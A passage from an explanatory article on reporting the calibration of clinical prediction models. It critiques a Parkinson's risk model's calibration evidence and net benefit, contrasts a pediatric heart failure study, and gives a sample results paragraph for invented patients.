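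The paper gives no value for the calibration intercept or slope. It states that the slope of the calibration curve "deviates significantly" in the development data. This presumably refers to a bend in the curve, because the usual calibration slope of a logistic regression is automatically 1 in its development data and so can't deviate.

Liu and colleagues also don't state how many groups they used in the Hosmer–Lemeshow test or how they smoothed the curves. But they report sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds, which a reader can use to reconstruct a rough reliability diagram for the development data.

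| Predicted risk | People | With Parkinson's | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 288 | 42 | 15% |
| 30% to 60% | 743 | 336 | 45% |
| 60% to 90% | 381 | 312 | 82% |
| 90% or more | 143 | 120 | 84% |

The curve flattens at the top, where people with a predicted risk of 90% or more had the disease barely more often than those between 60% and 90%. The model predicted at least 129 cases in the highest group, and 120 occurred. If the average predicted risk in that group was 95%, the model predicted 136 cases, and the group would add about 37 to the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic. With the usual ten groups, a total above about 15.5 gives a p-value below 0.05. An average close to 90% would add only about 6, so the reported p-value is possible but hard to reconcile with these counts.

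The validation plot may not test the published model. It shows an "apparent" curve and a "bias-corrected" one. These labels normally describe a model checked on the patients used to build it, which suggests that the software refitted the model to the 666 validation patients before drawing the curves. Liu and colleagues report no recalibration, but refitting would hide calibration errors just as recalibrating on the test data would.

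The Brier scores add little evidence about calibration. Predicting the event rate for everyone would score 0.25, and the model's scores were about a quarter lower, partly because of its discrimination. Liu and colleagues report confidence intervals for the AUROCs but not for the Brier scores. They also state that the model was better calibrated than the inflammation index alone, but they give no Brier score for the index. The index had an AUROC of 0.809 in the development data, compared with 0.802 for the full model.

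Finally, readers have to judge the model's errors at the threshold in use. Liu and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 30% for primary care, which also gave the highest F1 score. At that threshold, the model flagged 94.8% of people with Parkinson's and 67% of those without. If a clinic screened 1,000 people, 20 of whom had the disease, the model would flag about 19 of them and about 657 people without it. Net benefit would be −0.26, much worse than the 0 for referring nobody. The paper's decision curves look favorable because half the sample had the disease.

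A predicted risk of 30% would correspond to an actual risk of about 0.8% after adjusting for the event rate. A clinic might reasonably refer people with a 0.8% risk if the next test were harmless and cheap, but it would need to know that this was their actual risk.

The study supports the claim that the model separates these patients from these healthy people moderately well, but not that its calibration is acceptable, even in the development data. Liu and colleagues do say that external validation is mandatory before any clinical use.

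Better reporting doesn't require a larger study. *Clinical and Echocardiographic Determinants of Moderate Heart Failure in Children* (Utamayasa, Nastiti and colleagues, 2026) included only 219 patients. Its methods section specifies the calibration slope and intercept before and after correction for optimism, a Brier score compared with a null model, and a plot with confidence intervals, with the Hosmer–Lemeshow test only as a supplement. The plot's ten groups would hold about 22 children each, so the intervals would extend roughly 20 percentage points either way. Yet the abstract describes calibration only as "adequate", while giving the AUROC to three decimal places.

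### A reporting paragraph for the invented patients

Suppose the 1,000 invented patients came from an external validation, and doctors had chosen a 10% decision threshold beforehand. The results section could then read:

> The validation included 1,000 patients, of whom 90 (9.0%) had the event. The AUROC was 0.76 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.81). The model predicted 136 events, giving an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.66 (0.54 to 0.81). The calibration intercept, with the slope held at 1, was −0.53 (−0.76 to −0.30), and the calibration slope was 1.03 (0.81 to 1.26). The model overestimated risk in all five groups. At predicted risks of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%, the event rates were 3%, 6%, 12%, 30% and 60%. Only 20 patients had a predicted risk of 70%, so the event rate in that group is imprecise. The median predicted risk was 20% in patients with the event and 10% in those without. At the 10%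 threshold, net benefit was 0.020, compared with −0.011 for treating everyone and 0 for treating nobody. Lowering the intercept by 0.53 raised net benefit to 0.033 in the same patients, but this gain needs to be confirmed in other patients.

The reliability diagram, the decision curve and a plot of the predicted risks by outcome would accompany this paragraph. The methods section would state where and when the patients received care, how long follow-up lasted, how the researchers handled missing outcomes, and which subgroups they chose in advance.
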